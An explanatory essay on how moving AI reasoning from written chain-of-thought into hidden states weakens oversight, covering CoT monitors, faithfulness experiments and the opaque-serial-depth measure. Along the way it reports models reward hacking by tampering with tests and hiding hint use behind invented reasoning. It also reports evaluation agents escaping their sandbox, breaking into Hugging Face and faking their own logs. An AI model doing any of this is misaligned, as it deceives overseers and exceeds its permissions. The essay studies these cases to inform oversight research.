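# What oversight loses when AI reasoning moves from text into latent computation

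## Written reasoning, latent reasoning and what overseers read

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, predicting each piece from everything before it. Since about 2024, developers have trained many of these models to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Researchers call this writing a chain of thought, or CoT. It makes models much better at hard problems, and people can read it.

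Overseers are the staff at AI companies, outside evaluators and government testers who read a model's chain of thought, often with help from other AI models. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides their work into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A chain of thought can help with all three because models often write down what they are about to do and why. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that was misled by instructions planted on a web page and wrote in its reasoning, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

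Some newer designs do more of this work through latent reasoning, which is multi-step reasoning that stays in the model's internal numbers and never becomes text. The way models are built explains both why this is possible and why it was hard until recently.

### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that takes in and puts out tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model first converts each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, which a stack of layers then changes one layer at a time. The list after any layer is called a hidden state, or activation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes two basic components of the stack. Attention layers move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptron layers process the information at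 each position. At the top, the model turns the final hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling step picks one. One run through this process is called a forward pass. It produces one token, which is added to the end of the text before the next pass begins.

Sampling a token discards a great deal of information. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) note in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that a token drawn from a vocabulary of size |V| carries at most log₂|V| bits. For a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, that is 17 bits, whereas a hidden state of 4,000 numbers stored at 16 bits each takes up 64,000 bits.

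The model keeps some of the other numbers. It caches intermediate results from earlier tokens, and attention layers use them when processing later tokens. But a layer can use only what lower layers computed at earlier positions. If a useful result first appears at layer 50 of an 80-layer model while it is processing one word, the first 50 layers have no access to that result in any later forward pass, and only the remaining 30 can build on it. If the result first appears at the top layer, no layers are left to build on it. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), which proposes a way around this restriction, also starts from the fact that standard attention never exposes deeper computation to shallower layers.

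This arrangement is useful because it makes training fast. No layer has to wait for a deeper layer's result from an earlier token, so a transformer can process all the positions in a training text at once. The model has to generate text token by token anyway, so, as Wang and colleagues remark, the restriction has no benefit during generation.

The written token is the way round. Once sampled, it enters at the bottom of the stack and gets the benefit of every layer. In a standard transformer this is the only path by which information from late layers can get back to early ones, which is why Korbak and colleagues describe the chain of thought as a form of working memory. A forward pass can do an enormous amount of work side by side, but the number of steps that depend on one another cannot exceed what the stack has room for. Any longer sequence of dependent steps has to go through the text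 at some point. (Researchers at Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, have turned this limit into a formal measure.)

### A multiplication carried out in writing

Consider 8493 × 7, done the way children learn it at school:

- 3 × 7 = 21, write 1, carry 2
- 9 × 7 + 2 = 65, write 5, carry 6
- 4 × 7 + 6 = 34, write 4, carry 3
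- 8 × 7 + 3 = 59, write 59

The answer is 59451. When a language model writes these lines, each forward pass needs to do only a little computation. By the second line, the carry of 2 is already in the text, so the first layer receives it like any other token and the model doesn't have to work out 3 × 7 again.

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, tested whether a model uses the steps it writes. They trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, on multiplication. It was nearly perfect when it wrote out its steps. Without them, it began to struggle at three digits by three digits and failed completely on larger numbers. They then altered single numbers in the written steps. In a longer problem that included 8493 × 7, they changed the first carry from 2 to 4. The model continued from the altered carry and got 59471 instead of 59451, which is what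 the schoolbook method gives if the second step is 9 × 7 + 4 = 67 instead of 9 × 7 + 2 = 65.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) tested models on problems that require combining a long series of operations into one net result. Small transformers reached perfect accuracy at every length with a written chain of reasoning, but fell to chance when the experimenters erased the chain altogether. Larger open-weight reasoning models also dropped back to their baseline.

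So the written steps matter, but it's less clear that they have to be readable. When Zhu and colleagues removed everything except numbers and symbols, the chain became unreadable but accuracy hardly changed. They also replaced the digits of each intermediate result with a single numerical vector. Multiplication was almost unaffected, although accuracy fell by 9% on one set of problems about finding the best path through a grid. The model needed a place to put its intermediate results. According to Korbak and colleagues, models usually write them in ordinary English because of pretraining, in which they learn to predict enormous quantities of human writing and so come to use words roughly as people do.

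### Three routes out of the text

Reasoning can leave the text without any change in architecture if the model does more within an ordinary forward pass. Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" with no written steps when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model forms an internal representation of Texas along the way, and that swapping it for California changes the answer to Sacramento. The interpretability company Goodfire found that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to make 14, and converting that to February, all in one pass. Newer models can also use meaningless filler text, which models released before 2024 could not. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that when Claude Opus 4.5 had to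 answer fairly easy competition maths problems immediately, its score rose from 45% to 51% if filler such as a string of counting numbers came before the answer. Filler gives a model more positions to compute at in parallel but adds no layers. Deliberately training a model to skip steps it used to write does not make the forward pass any deeper either, as Sheffield, Westover and colleagues point out in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026).

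Recurrent depth increases how much computation a model can do in sequence before it produces a token. A looped transformer runs some or all of its layers several times per token, feeding the output of a late layer back into an early one without writing anything in between. The resulting depth depends on how many layers the developer started with. Running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as an ordinary 120-layer model, while running 120 layers twice gives double that. The open research model Huginn-3.5B works this way. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found that extra loops only marginally improved its results on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, and left it far behind models that wrote their steps out. That evidence comes from one small model, though, and according to a press report relayed by Hashim (2026) in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about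 it?*, OpenAI has since used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra.

Continuous thoughts go furthest in moving reasoning out of text. Instead of sampling a token, the software takes the hidden state from the top of the stack and feeds it back in at the bottom as the next input. It can do this many times before the model returns to text and gives its answer. Coconut, which researchers at Meta published in 2024, is the standard example. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) describes the fed-back states as having no inherent textual interpretation. Each one starts another pass through the whole stack, so a thousand in a row would give a thousand times the unwritten depth of a single forward pass, by the reckoning of Sheffield and colleagues. The full-bandwidth transformer is a hybrid that samples a token as usual, then feeds back both the token and the hidden state. An overseer would still see fluent text, but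 a second, much wider channel would run beside it. This may be the more awkward case for oversight, since the text would not appear to have anything missing.

Latent reasoning is informally called "neuralese", a word that causes some confusion. According to *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, some researchers use it for indefinitely long chains of recurrent hidden states and others for an alien language written in tokens. The paper's taxonomy uses the word only for the first, a definition that would exclude the Dallas example.

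### Why developers want it

A model that reasons in text needs a forward pass for every token, including those that only make the sentence grammatical. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, lists lower generation cost and faster inference among the advantages of reasoning silently. Looping also has commercial appeal because, as Hashim explains, it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model.

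*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) argues that the expressive bandwidth of natural language limits written reasoning. The gap between a token's 17 bits and a full hidden state suggests how much proponents of latent reasoning hope to gain. The best recent evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained one-billion-parameter models on up to 400 billion tokens. Feeding the hidden state back let these models match or approach standard models trained on roughly 1.5 times as much text, while adding less than 1% to the computation per token. The models also tended to write shorter chains of thought, as one would expect if part of the working had moved into the hidden states.

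A model with a billion parameters is very small by current standards, and the gain might shrink in larger models. Comparisons in this literature are also weaker than they look, because most studies test their models against baselines that do no reasoning and seldom against each other, as *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* notes. Still, if a saving of that size held for large models, a commercial developer would find it hard to pass up.

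### A record and a faithful record

A model can produce a readable chain of thought that is not faithful, meaning that it does not match what actually produced the answer. Estimates of what oversight loses when reasoning becomes latent should therefore not assume that every chain of thought is a true account.

Anthropic researchers found that Claude can add 36 and 59 without writing any steps, using two parallel internal paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that works out its last digit. Asked how it got 95, Claude describes carrying the 1. It gave that explanation after answering, so it is not strictly a chain of thought, but chains of thought can also misdescribe the model's computation. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, the researchers could see the intermediate step, the square root of 64, represented inside the model. But when it had to find the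 cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation that they could find no trace of. If the prompt contained a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to that answer. The missing calculation may still have happened, because the researchers' tools are limited. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

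Faithfulness can vary from line to line. In one multiplication, Zhu and colleagues changed a carry from 0 to 9 in the working for 7967 × 1000. The next digit changed as it should have, but the model's final figure for that product did not. The model seems to have learned to copy a number when multiplying by 1, so the written carry had no effect on that line's result.

Whether a chain of thought is more than decoration depends mainly on how difficult the task is. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks on which a model *needs* to write out its reasoning to succeed from tasks on which it merely tends to. When the model needs to write, some of the text must contribute to its answer, though they add that the incriminating part might be short enough to stay in the hidden states. When it merely tends to, a clean-looking chain proves very little. An overseer therefore loses little when latent reasoning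 replaces decorative text, but on tasks long enough to force the model to write, the overseer loses evidence that the model would have had to produce.

### The comparison with people

People also reason in ways they can't report. An experienced physician may recognise an illness at once but explain poorly how they did it. Psychologists and the builders of expert systems (programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement) spent decades trying to uncover this kind of reasoning. Like someone overseeing a latent-reasoning model, they could observe skilled performance but had no written record of the reasoning behind it, and the explanations they were given might be invented. Their successes and failures are therefore a fair guide to how far questioning and observation can go. The main difference is that engineers can copy a model, rerun it on the same question as often as they like, and measure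 or alter any number inside it. None of this was possible with a physician's brain. According to the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, it is not unusual for researchers to use recordings of how every neuron in a network responds to millions of inputs. The human cases therefore probably understate what overseers can learn about a model, though complete access does not by itself bring understanding. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its researchers needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words.

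## OpenAI's monitors: what written reasoning told overseers

The loss depends on how much overseers learned from written reasoning, which OpenAI has tried to measure twice.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues, followed a model through reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which software scores the model's attempts and strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. In each task, the model received a half-built code repository and instructions to make all the unit tests (small automatic checks that a piece of code does its job) pass. The model alternated between writing reasoning and taking actions such as viewing or editing files. It could pass honestly by writing the missing code, or it could tamper with the tests, which is a form of reward hacking, or earning the score without doing what the designers wanted.

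The researchers repurposed GPT-4o, a chat model, as the monitor with a simple prompt. One version received only the agent's actions (its code edits and commands). The other also received the chain of thought and was far more effective. OpenAI's chart of the training run shows a clear band of hacks that only the second version caught, while the hacks that only the first caught are barely visible.

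Reading the model's reasoning worked because the model was so open about what it was doing. It often wrote "Let's hack". In one run it wrote that it would add a function to skip every test, and then did so. The reasoning adds little in a case like this, since anyone who read the edit would see the same thing. It matters more when the edit is long. OpenAI gives the example of a bug planted in 10,000 lines of new code. A reviewer might never find it by reading the code, but would find it much more easily if the agent had written down its plan. OpenAI therefore expects the gap between the two monitors to widen as agents take on more complex work. That's plausible, but the comparison covered only cheating on coding tasks and didn't test whether the gap widens.

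### Scoring a monitor

A single coding experiment can't show how monitorable a model is in general. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations, spread over 24 environments, and defined monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. The evaluations use three methods:

- Intervention tests change one thing in the agent's surroundings, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning why the agent's behaviour changed.
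- Process tests use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires certain theorems. Human experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to say which one the model took.
- Outcome-property tests use behaviour that researchers can check independently, such as whether a piece of code cheats. The monitor has to predict the result of that check from the agent's reasoning or actions.

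The score, g-mean², is the true positive rate (the share of real cases that the monitor flags) multiplied by the true negative rate (the share of innocent cases that it doesn't flag). Suppose an agent cheats in 50 of 1,000 runs. A monitor that flags 45 of those 50, and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 honest runs, scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A monitor that never flags anything is right 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the first monitor, but it scores 0 × 1 = 0. Flagging every run also scores 0, and deciding by coin toss scores about 0.25.

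A monitor with a high score may still be impractical. If only one run in 10,000 went wrong, the monitor that scored 0.81 would raise about a thousand false alarms for every run that did.

Intervention tests need to correct for cases where the model would have given the hinted answer anyway. If it gives that answer in 20% of runs without the hint and 80% with it, the hint accounts for 60 of the 80 percentage points, or three quarters of the hinted answers. A monitor should not be expected to find traces of the hint in the remaining quarter.

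Chance can also look like a real effect. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, on which the monitor's score seemed to drop late in a training run. The drop came from problems on which the model had made ordinary mistakes, not from the model hiding its sandbagging. The team now uses some of the runs to decide whether an intervention had a real effect and the rest to score the monitor. Under that rule, too few valid cases remain after about step 600 to report any score. A falling score, like some seen in 2026, therefore doesn't by itself prove that a model has become more secretive.

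### What longer reasoning adds

In almost every setting that OpenAI studied, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that read only actions and final answers. Giving monitors more time to think also helped more when they could read the chain of thought. Most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable, but scores were very low on Scruples, which tests for reasoning about how to please the user.

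Models that reasoned at greater length were generally easier to monitor. To see how model size affects this, OpenAI trained a family of models spanning a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and compared them at equal capability. A larger model does more computation per token, so more of its reasoning can happen in hidden states. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match the capability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra compute needed to run the smaller model this way a "monitorability tax". The size of the effect is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and one was noticeably off the trend. The direction is what one would expect if overseers learn less from a model that does more of its reasoning in hidden states.

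The researchers also questioned the models afterwards, with prompts such as "Did you do something sketchy?" This made monitoring more accurate, especially when the original reasoning had been short. But accuracy improved less when the monitor was given only the model's reply than when it was also given the reasoning the model wrote before replying. OpenAI concluded that the models were not forthcoming in their replies. These preliminary results suggest that asking a model to explain itself may not make up for missing reasoning.

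### Detection, repair and audit

For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and examined five sources of evidence about a model: its behaviour, its chain of thought, its internal activations, its memory, and training for honesty. In a summary of the report, Taylor ranks the chain of thought as the most informative monitoring signal at present. Watching actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight, because some harmful actions are obviously incriminating, but it isn't enough. Methods that examine a model's internals are a promising backstop but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning will become dominant.

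The most immediate use of written reasoning is to catch misbehaviour as it happens. Guan and colleagues report that OpenAI already does this with agents it runs inside the company.

Developers also use the reasoning to fix problems in training. During the coding run that Baker and colleagues studied, the model found two hacks that worked in nearly every training environment. Each time the team noticed one, it patched the bugs behind it, and the rate of hacking fell sharply. Training a model directly against what monitors flag is riskier, because it can make the reasoning less informative.

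Auditors who examine a model before release also have to work out whether it is behaving well only because it has recognised that it is in a test. They can't tell from its behaviour alone, but its written reasoning sometimes shows that it has recognised the test. OpenAI counts this among the benefits of reading the reasoning, along with evidence of harmful goals that haven't yet shown up in the model's behaviour. Auditors also have to convince decision-makers to act. According to Taylor, chains of thought are among the most compelling evidence for doing so, presumably because people can understand them without a specialist's help.

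### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third was from Redwood Research and was working with them. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought, and on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on an improvised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

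The agents seem to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how their automated scorer worked, though an investigator who saw only the break-in might reasonably guess that they wanted to steal the answers to their test. Many of them had received tasks that, through an oversight, were impossible to complete, and they wanted to trick the scorer into passing them. They also believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI had not implemented any such check, but the belief explains why so many of them researched ways to falsify their own logs.

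Those attempts to falsify logs would have been especially easy to misread without the written reasoning, because agents that tamper with the record of their own actions appear to be hiding from their human overseers. In the cases METR saw, the reasoning about tampering was always about fooling the automated scorer, not people. That doesn't make the behaviour harmless, but it suggests a different problem that needs a different fix.

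The reasoning also showed that the agents recognised the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought the group's research into cheating would be broadly useful and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

In some places the reasoning was more trustworthy than the record of actions. About 7% of the transcripts showed clear signs that an agent had made the log display one command while it ran another. After one of these fakes, the agent immediately noted in its reasoning that it had worked. The agents showed little interest in altering their chains of thought, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too. METR tentatively suggests that because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, the agents may have learned not to worry about a scorer reading them. The faked entries METR found were small tests, and it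 could not rule out having missed more convincing ones.

Much of the coordination METR described, and some of the motives, would have been visible on the agents' message board even if the agents had reasoned silently. Agents that reason in hidden states may still have to write to each other in words. The chains of thought mainly added an account of why each agent joined in and whether it knew that it shouldn't.

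The record was also hard to use. The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable. The investigation used roughly $400,000 of computing credits. Some of the reasoning was so compressed that the investigators couldn't tell what the agent meant.

The written record also didn't lead anyone to stop the attack. The intrusion ended on July 13, and OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it detected suspicious activity on July 19. OpenAI argues in the report that the guardrails in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe, but the evaluation ran without them. There had been signs since May, when an agent in a training run couldn't reach a protein database, reasoned that another agent might have the file, and left a note asking for it. Other agents found notes like this one and began leaving their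 own. Because the reasoning was available, OpenAI could trace an early version of the message board to a request for a missing file.

Outsiders rarely get this kind of access. Public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that these reports usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought. The Decoder reported that METR wants future investigators to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to rerun every model involved. Investigators could rerun a model to test their guesses about its motives even if it reasoned without writing its reasoning down. METR couldn't do this with the main model in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI said that model was unavailable even to its own researchers.

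### Knowledge, intent and the law

Whether someone has broken the law often depends on what they knew and intended, which makes the law hard to apply to AI agents. Sokhansanj's *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (2026) points out that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, but OpenAI says its models' actions in the Hugging Face case were unintended. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* describes a more basic problem. The law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons, so it is unclear how an agent could break the law at all. LawAI wants developers to design agents that refuse to act illegally. But when a rule depends on knowledge or purpose, someone would still need evidence of what the agent knew or was trying to do.

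O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI that overseers cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not make AI more capable in ways that make it harder to scrutinize. In the Hugging Face transcripts, an agent wrote that a break-in was outside its assignment and then joined it. If a human employee had done this, a prosecutor would treat the note as evidence of knowledge. An agent that reasoned in hidden states could do the same damage without leaving such a note.

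An agent's stored chain of thought may be more useful for judging the developer than the agent, because it shows what warning signs the company had and when. It is not a confession, and no court can usefully punish an agent. Current law does little to protect this evidence. According to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026), California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report certain safety incidents, but they do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence a company must keep.

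### What the text never gave

Models also left things out of their written reasoning. In April 2025 Anthropic published an experiment by Chen and colleagues that tested how often models disclose an influence on their answers. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. Some were fairly innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Others suggested wrongdoing, such as a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to a system and then giving the answer. After confirming that a hint had influenced the answer, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it.

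The method builds on work from 2023, and the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains its logic. If a biasing feature changes a model's answer but never appears in the chain of thought, the written reasoning can't be the only route from question to answer.

| Share of cases in which the model mentioned the hint | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all types of hint | 25% | 39% |
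| Hints of the "unauthorised access" type | 41% | 19% |

The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average, so the models weren't omitting it to save space. Further training on hard maths and coding problems made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the faithfulness rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

In another part of the study, Anthropic trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time. In most of the settings they admitted it in less than 2% of cases, and they often made up an argument for the wrong answer instead. (People also give sincere but false accounts of why they chose something.)

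These percentages are rough. Researchers who repeated the hint test in 2026 could not reproduce the DeepSeek figures, and their results depended heavily on which model judged the reasoning. Newer Claude models still followed hints, but followed wrong ones less often than older models did.

Models also give unfaithful reasoning when no hint has been planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" in separate conversations. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 16.3% of the pairs unfaithfully, ChatGPT-4o 7.0% and DeepSeek R1 5.3%.

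Both companies studied reward hacking, but OpenAI's model often mentioned it in its written reasoning and Anthropic's models almost never did, most likely because OpenAI's tasks took more work. Choosing option C because a hint points to it takes almost no reasoning, so a model can do it within a forward pass. Subverting a set of software tests means finding the relevant files, working out what they check and planning an edit. Anthropic cautioned that its tasks were not hard enough to require a chain of thought. It also found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, which is consistent with this explanation because a hint is just as easy to follow when the question is hard.

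Korbak and colleagues drew this distinction between needing to write out reasoning and merely tending to. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) replies to the hint experiments on similar grounds. METR suggests treating the chain of thought more as a scratchpad that helps a model remember and plan than as a story the model tells about itself. METR ran modified versions of Anthropic's tests and, according to a summary in PulseAugur's *AI chain-of-thought reasoning is informative for safety analysis despite unfaithfulness*, found that the models were almost always faithful when the reasoning was complex enough to require a chain of thought. METR also built a detector that could often identify when a model had used a clue, even though the model's reasoning was unfaithful.

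Guan and colleagues add that a chain of thought can be incomplete without being misleading. If a model doing long multiplication skips the step 2 × 2 = 4, its written reasoning is not fully faithful, but a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the working. Monitoring fails when the text omits something the monitor can't fill in, or when the monitor can't interpret the text. How much a model can leave out depends on how much it can compute before it has to write something down.

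## Opaque serial depth: measuring how much reasoning can go unwritten

A standard transformer can do only a limited amount of computation before it must output text. In 2026, researchers found a way to quantify that limit, so developers can now compare architectures before training them.

Opaque serial depth is based on the claim by Korbak and colleagues that a transformer has to write out its reasoning on hard enough tasks, because it has too few layers to do all the steps internally. A task is "hard" in this sense if it takes many steps that depend on one another. Naming an obscure medieval bishop is hard for most people but takes few dependent steps. Putting a number through the same scrambling rule a thousand times takes many, because each round is easy but needs the result of the one before.

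### Circuit depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the limit using circuit depth, a concept from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. They decided against the obvious method, counting layers, because it's unclear what counts as a layer, or why a complicated attention layer should count the same as a simple one.

A circuit breaks a computation into small operations called gates. In this version, a gate either combines two numbers, such as by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output, so extra gates that run in parallel don't increase it. For example, a circuit can add eight numbers in three steps by adding them in four pairs, then adding the four results in two pairs, then adding the last two. Adding them one at a time would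 take seven steps. In general, a circuit can add n numbers in log₂ n steps, rounded up.

The circuit depth of a neural network is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit how large the circuit can be, because otherwise a gigantic lookup table could replace almost any amount of reasoning. They apply the method to a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

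- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and then applies a function that turns negative numbers into zero. The four units work at the same time, so this takes 2 steps.
- In the second hidden layer, each unit multiplies its four inputs by weights (1 step), adds the four products (2 steps) and applies the function again (1 step), which makes 4.
- The output unit multiplies its four inputs by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), which makes 3.

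The total, 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, is an upper bound because a shallower circuit might do the same job. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, so the published figures for real models are also upper bounds.

Theory suggests that depth matters for oversight. If some widely believed conjectures are true, shallow circuits can't solve certain problems that ordinary computers can solve efficiently. One is a standard form of planning, in which an agent chooses a series of actions whose results are uncertain. A network of limited depth should therefore struggle to do much planning in a single forward pass. But the theorems describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so we can't tell from them how elaborate a plan a network can compute in a few thousand steps.

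### Restarting the count at readable points

Brown-Cohen and colleagues mark some points in the computation as interpretable nodes, meaning that people can understand what is there. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one set of interpretable nodes and the next. In an ordinary transformer, every token is an interpretable node, so the count restarts at each one. An answer that takes 10,000 tokens of reasoning therefore has the opaque serial depth of a single forward pass.

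The table gives their upper bounds for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. T is the length of the text in tokens.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound | Bound at maximum text length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

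Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 steps to the smallest model's bound. Model size has a somewhat larger effect. The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as the smallest, but its bound is 2.6 times as high.

Working out these bounds by hand can take several hours for a new architecture. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that does it in seconds, although its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than those worked out by hand. For a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only part of its network for each token, the program gave a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They conclude that such models probably have less depth than conventional ones, but the comparison is loose because the mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers to Gemma's 48 and they measured it on a far shorter text.

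### How depth grows in other architectures

Architecture affects opaque serial depth much more than model size does. In the next table, L is the number of layers, T is the number of tokens, and D is the width, or how many numbers a hidden state contains. The formulas leave out constant factors, so they show how depth grows but don't give actual depths.

| Architecture | Growth of opaque serial depth |
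|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D |
| Continuous thoughts | L × number of thoughts × (log T + log D) |
| Persistent unreadable memory | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

A recurrent network here means one that passes a hidden state from each token to the next within a layer, unlike a looped transformer, which repeats layers for the same token. In a recurrent network with L layers and T tokens, unwritten reasoning can move up a layer or across to the next token but never back down, so it can take at most L + T steps. Continuous thoughts remove that restriction because each one returns to the first layer and passes through every layer again. With 60 layers and 10,000 tokens or thoughts, the longest unwritten path has about 60 steps in an ordinary transformer, 10,060 in a recurrent network and 600,000 with continuous thoughts.

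Persistent memory made of hidden states is worse still. In each conversation, a model could read a stored item, work on it further and write it back, so one item might contain the results of any amount of earlier reasoning. Counting how often the model writes to the memory would give an upper limit on the depth, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that limit to be too high to reassure anyone. Memory that stores readable text doesn't add to the depth.

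### Which nodes count as readable

All these figures depend on which nodes count as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit they have no precise definition. They suggest checking whether someone who sees only the node can answer questions about the model's reasoning, or considering how the node was trained. If it was trained mostly to imitate human writing, its contents probably mean what they appear to mean. Researchers can also replace the text with a paraphrase. If the model then does worse, it may have been relying on something in the wording that people can't see.

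These judgements can greatly change the result. Some experimental models feed back a weighted mixture of several candidate tokens at each step instead of picking one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still call the mixture interpretable because it is made of ordinary tokens. Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, would not, because the model never saw such mixtures in pretraining. For a chain of 1,000 such steps, the opaque serial depths they would calculate differ by a factor of about 1,000.

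Sheffield and colleagues wanted a rule that developers could apply before training. In their version, published as a paper in November 2026, the count restarts only at nodes that are "natural-language-rooted". A node has to meet three conditions:

- Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that node. Code, images and audio qualify as well as prose.
- Virtually every token the node can produce got its meaning from pretraining. This excludes continuous thoughts, and also chains of thought written in newly invented symbols.
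- Nobody has altered the model so that it treats the tokens as a different kind of data.

The last condition is meant to close a loophole. Without it, a developer could pass hidden states through a natural language autoencoder, which turns them into sentences and back again, and then argue that the model reasons in English. If the sentences preserved nearly everything in the hidden states, they could be a code for those states, in which case the reasoning would be as opaque as before.

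The rule also forbids backpropagation through the node. Backpropagation, the usual way of training a neural network, traces an error backwards through the computation and adjusts whatever contributed to it. In an ordinary language model, it stops at each sampled token. If it could continue through the tokens, training might turn them into the signals most useful to the next layer, regardless of what they meant to people.

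### A worked example

Sheffield and colleagues also allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so several small operations can often merge into one. That brings their bound for Gemma 3 1B down to 1,954, less than half the earlier figure for the same model. Depths are therefore only comparable if the same method produced them. For a standard transformer they give this approximation, in which ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up:

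depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ length⌉ + 17)

Most of the depth comes from summing long lists of numbers. Each layer has four sums over lists roughly as long as the hidden state, and another over the tokens in the text. The 17 consists of 7 steps for a sum over 128 numbers inside the attention layer, 2 because one of the four long lists is typically four times as long as the hidden state, and 8 for smaller operations.

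Take an invented model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text length of 131,072 tokens. Since log₂ 8,192 is 13 and log₂ 131,072 is 17, its depth is

60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 × 86 = 5,160.

The depth would be 10,320 if the model ran all its layers twice for each token, and 5,160,000 if it had 1,000 continuous thoughts before writing anything.

According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. They estimate that ordinary scaling increases depth by about 22% a year, which doubles it every three to four years. Running the layers twice therefore adds about as much depth as three to four years of ordinary scaling. At the same rate, ordinary scaling would take more than 30 years to match the thousandfold increase from continuous thoughts.

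Small design choices can affect opaque serial depth as much as the number of loops does. Sheffield and colleagues mention a proposed looped transformer that shares its cache of earlier results between layers at different depths. Early layers could use what later layers had computed for previous tokens, so the opaque serial depth would grow in proportion to the length of the text. We therefore can't tell how deep a model is from a press report that a company has "looped" it.

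### Testing the measure

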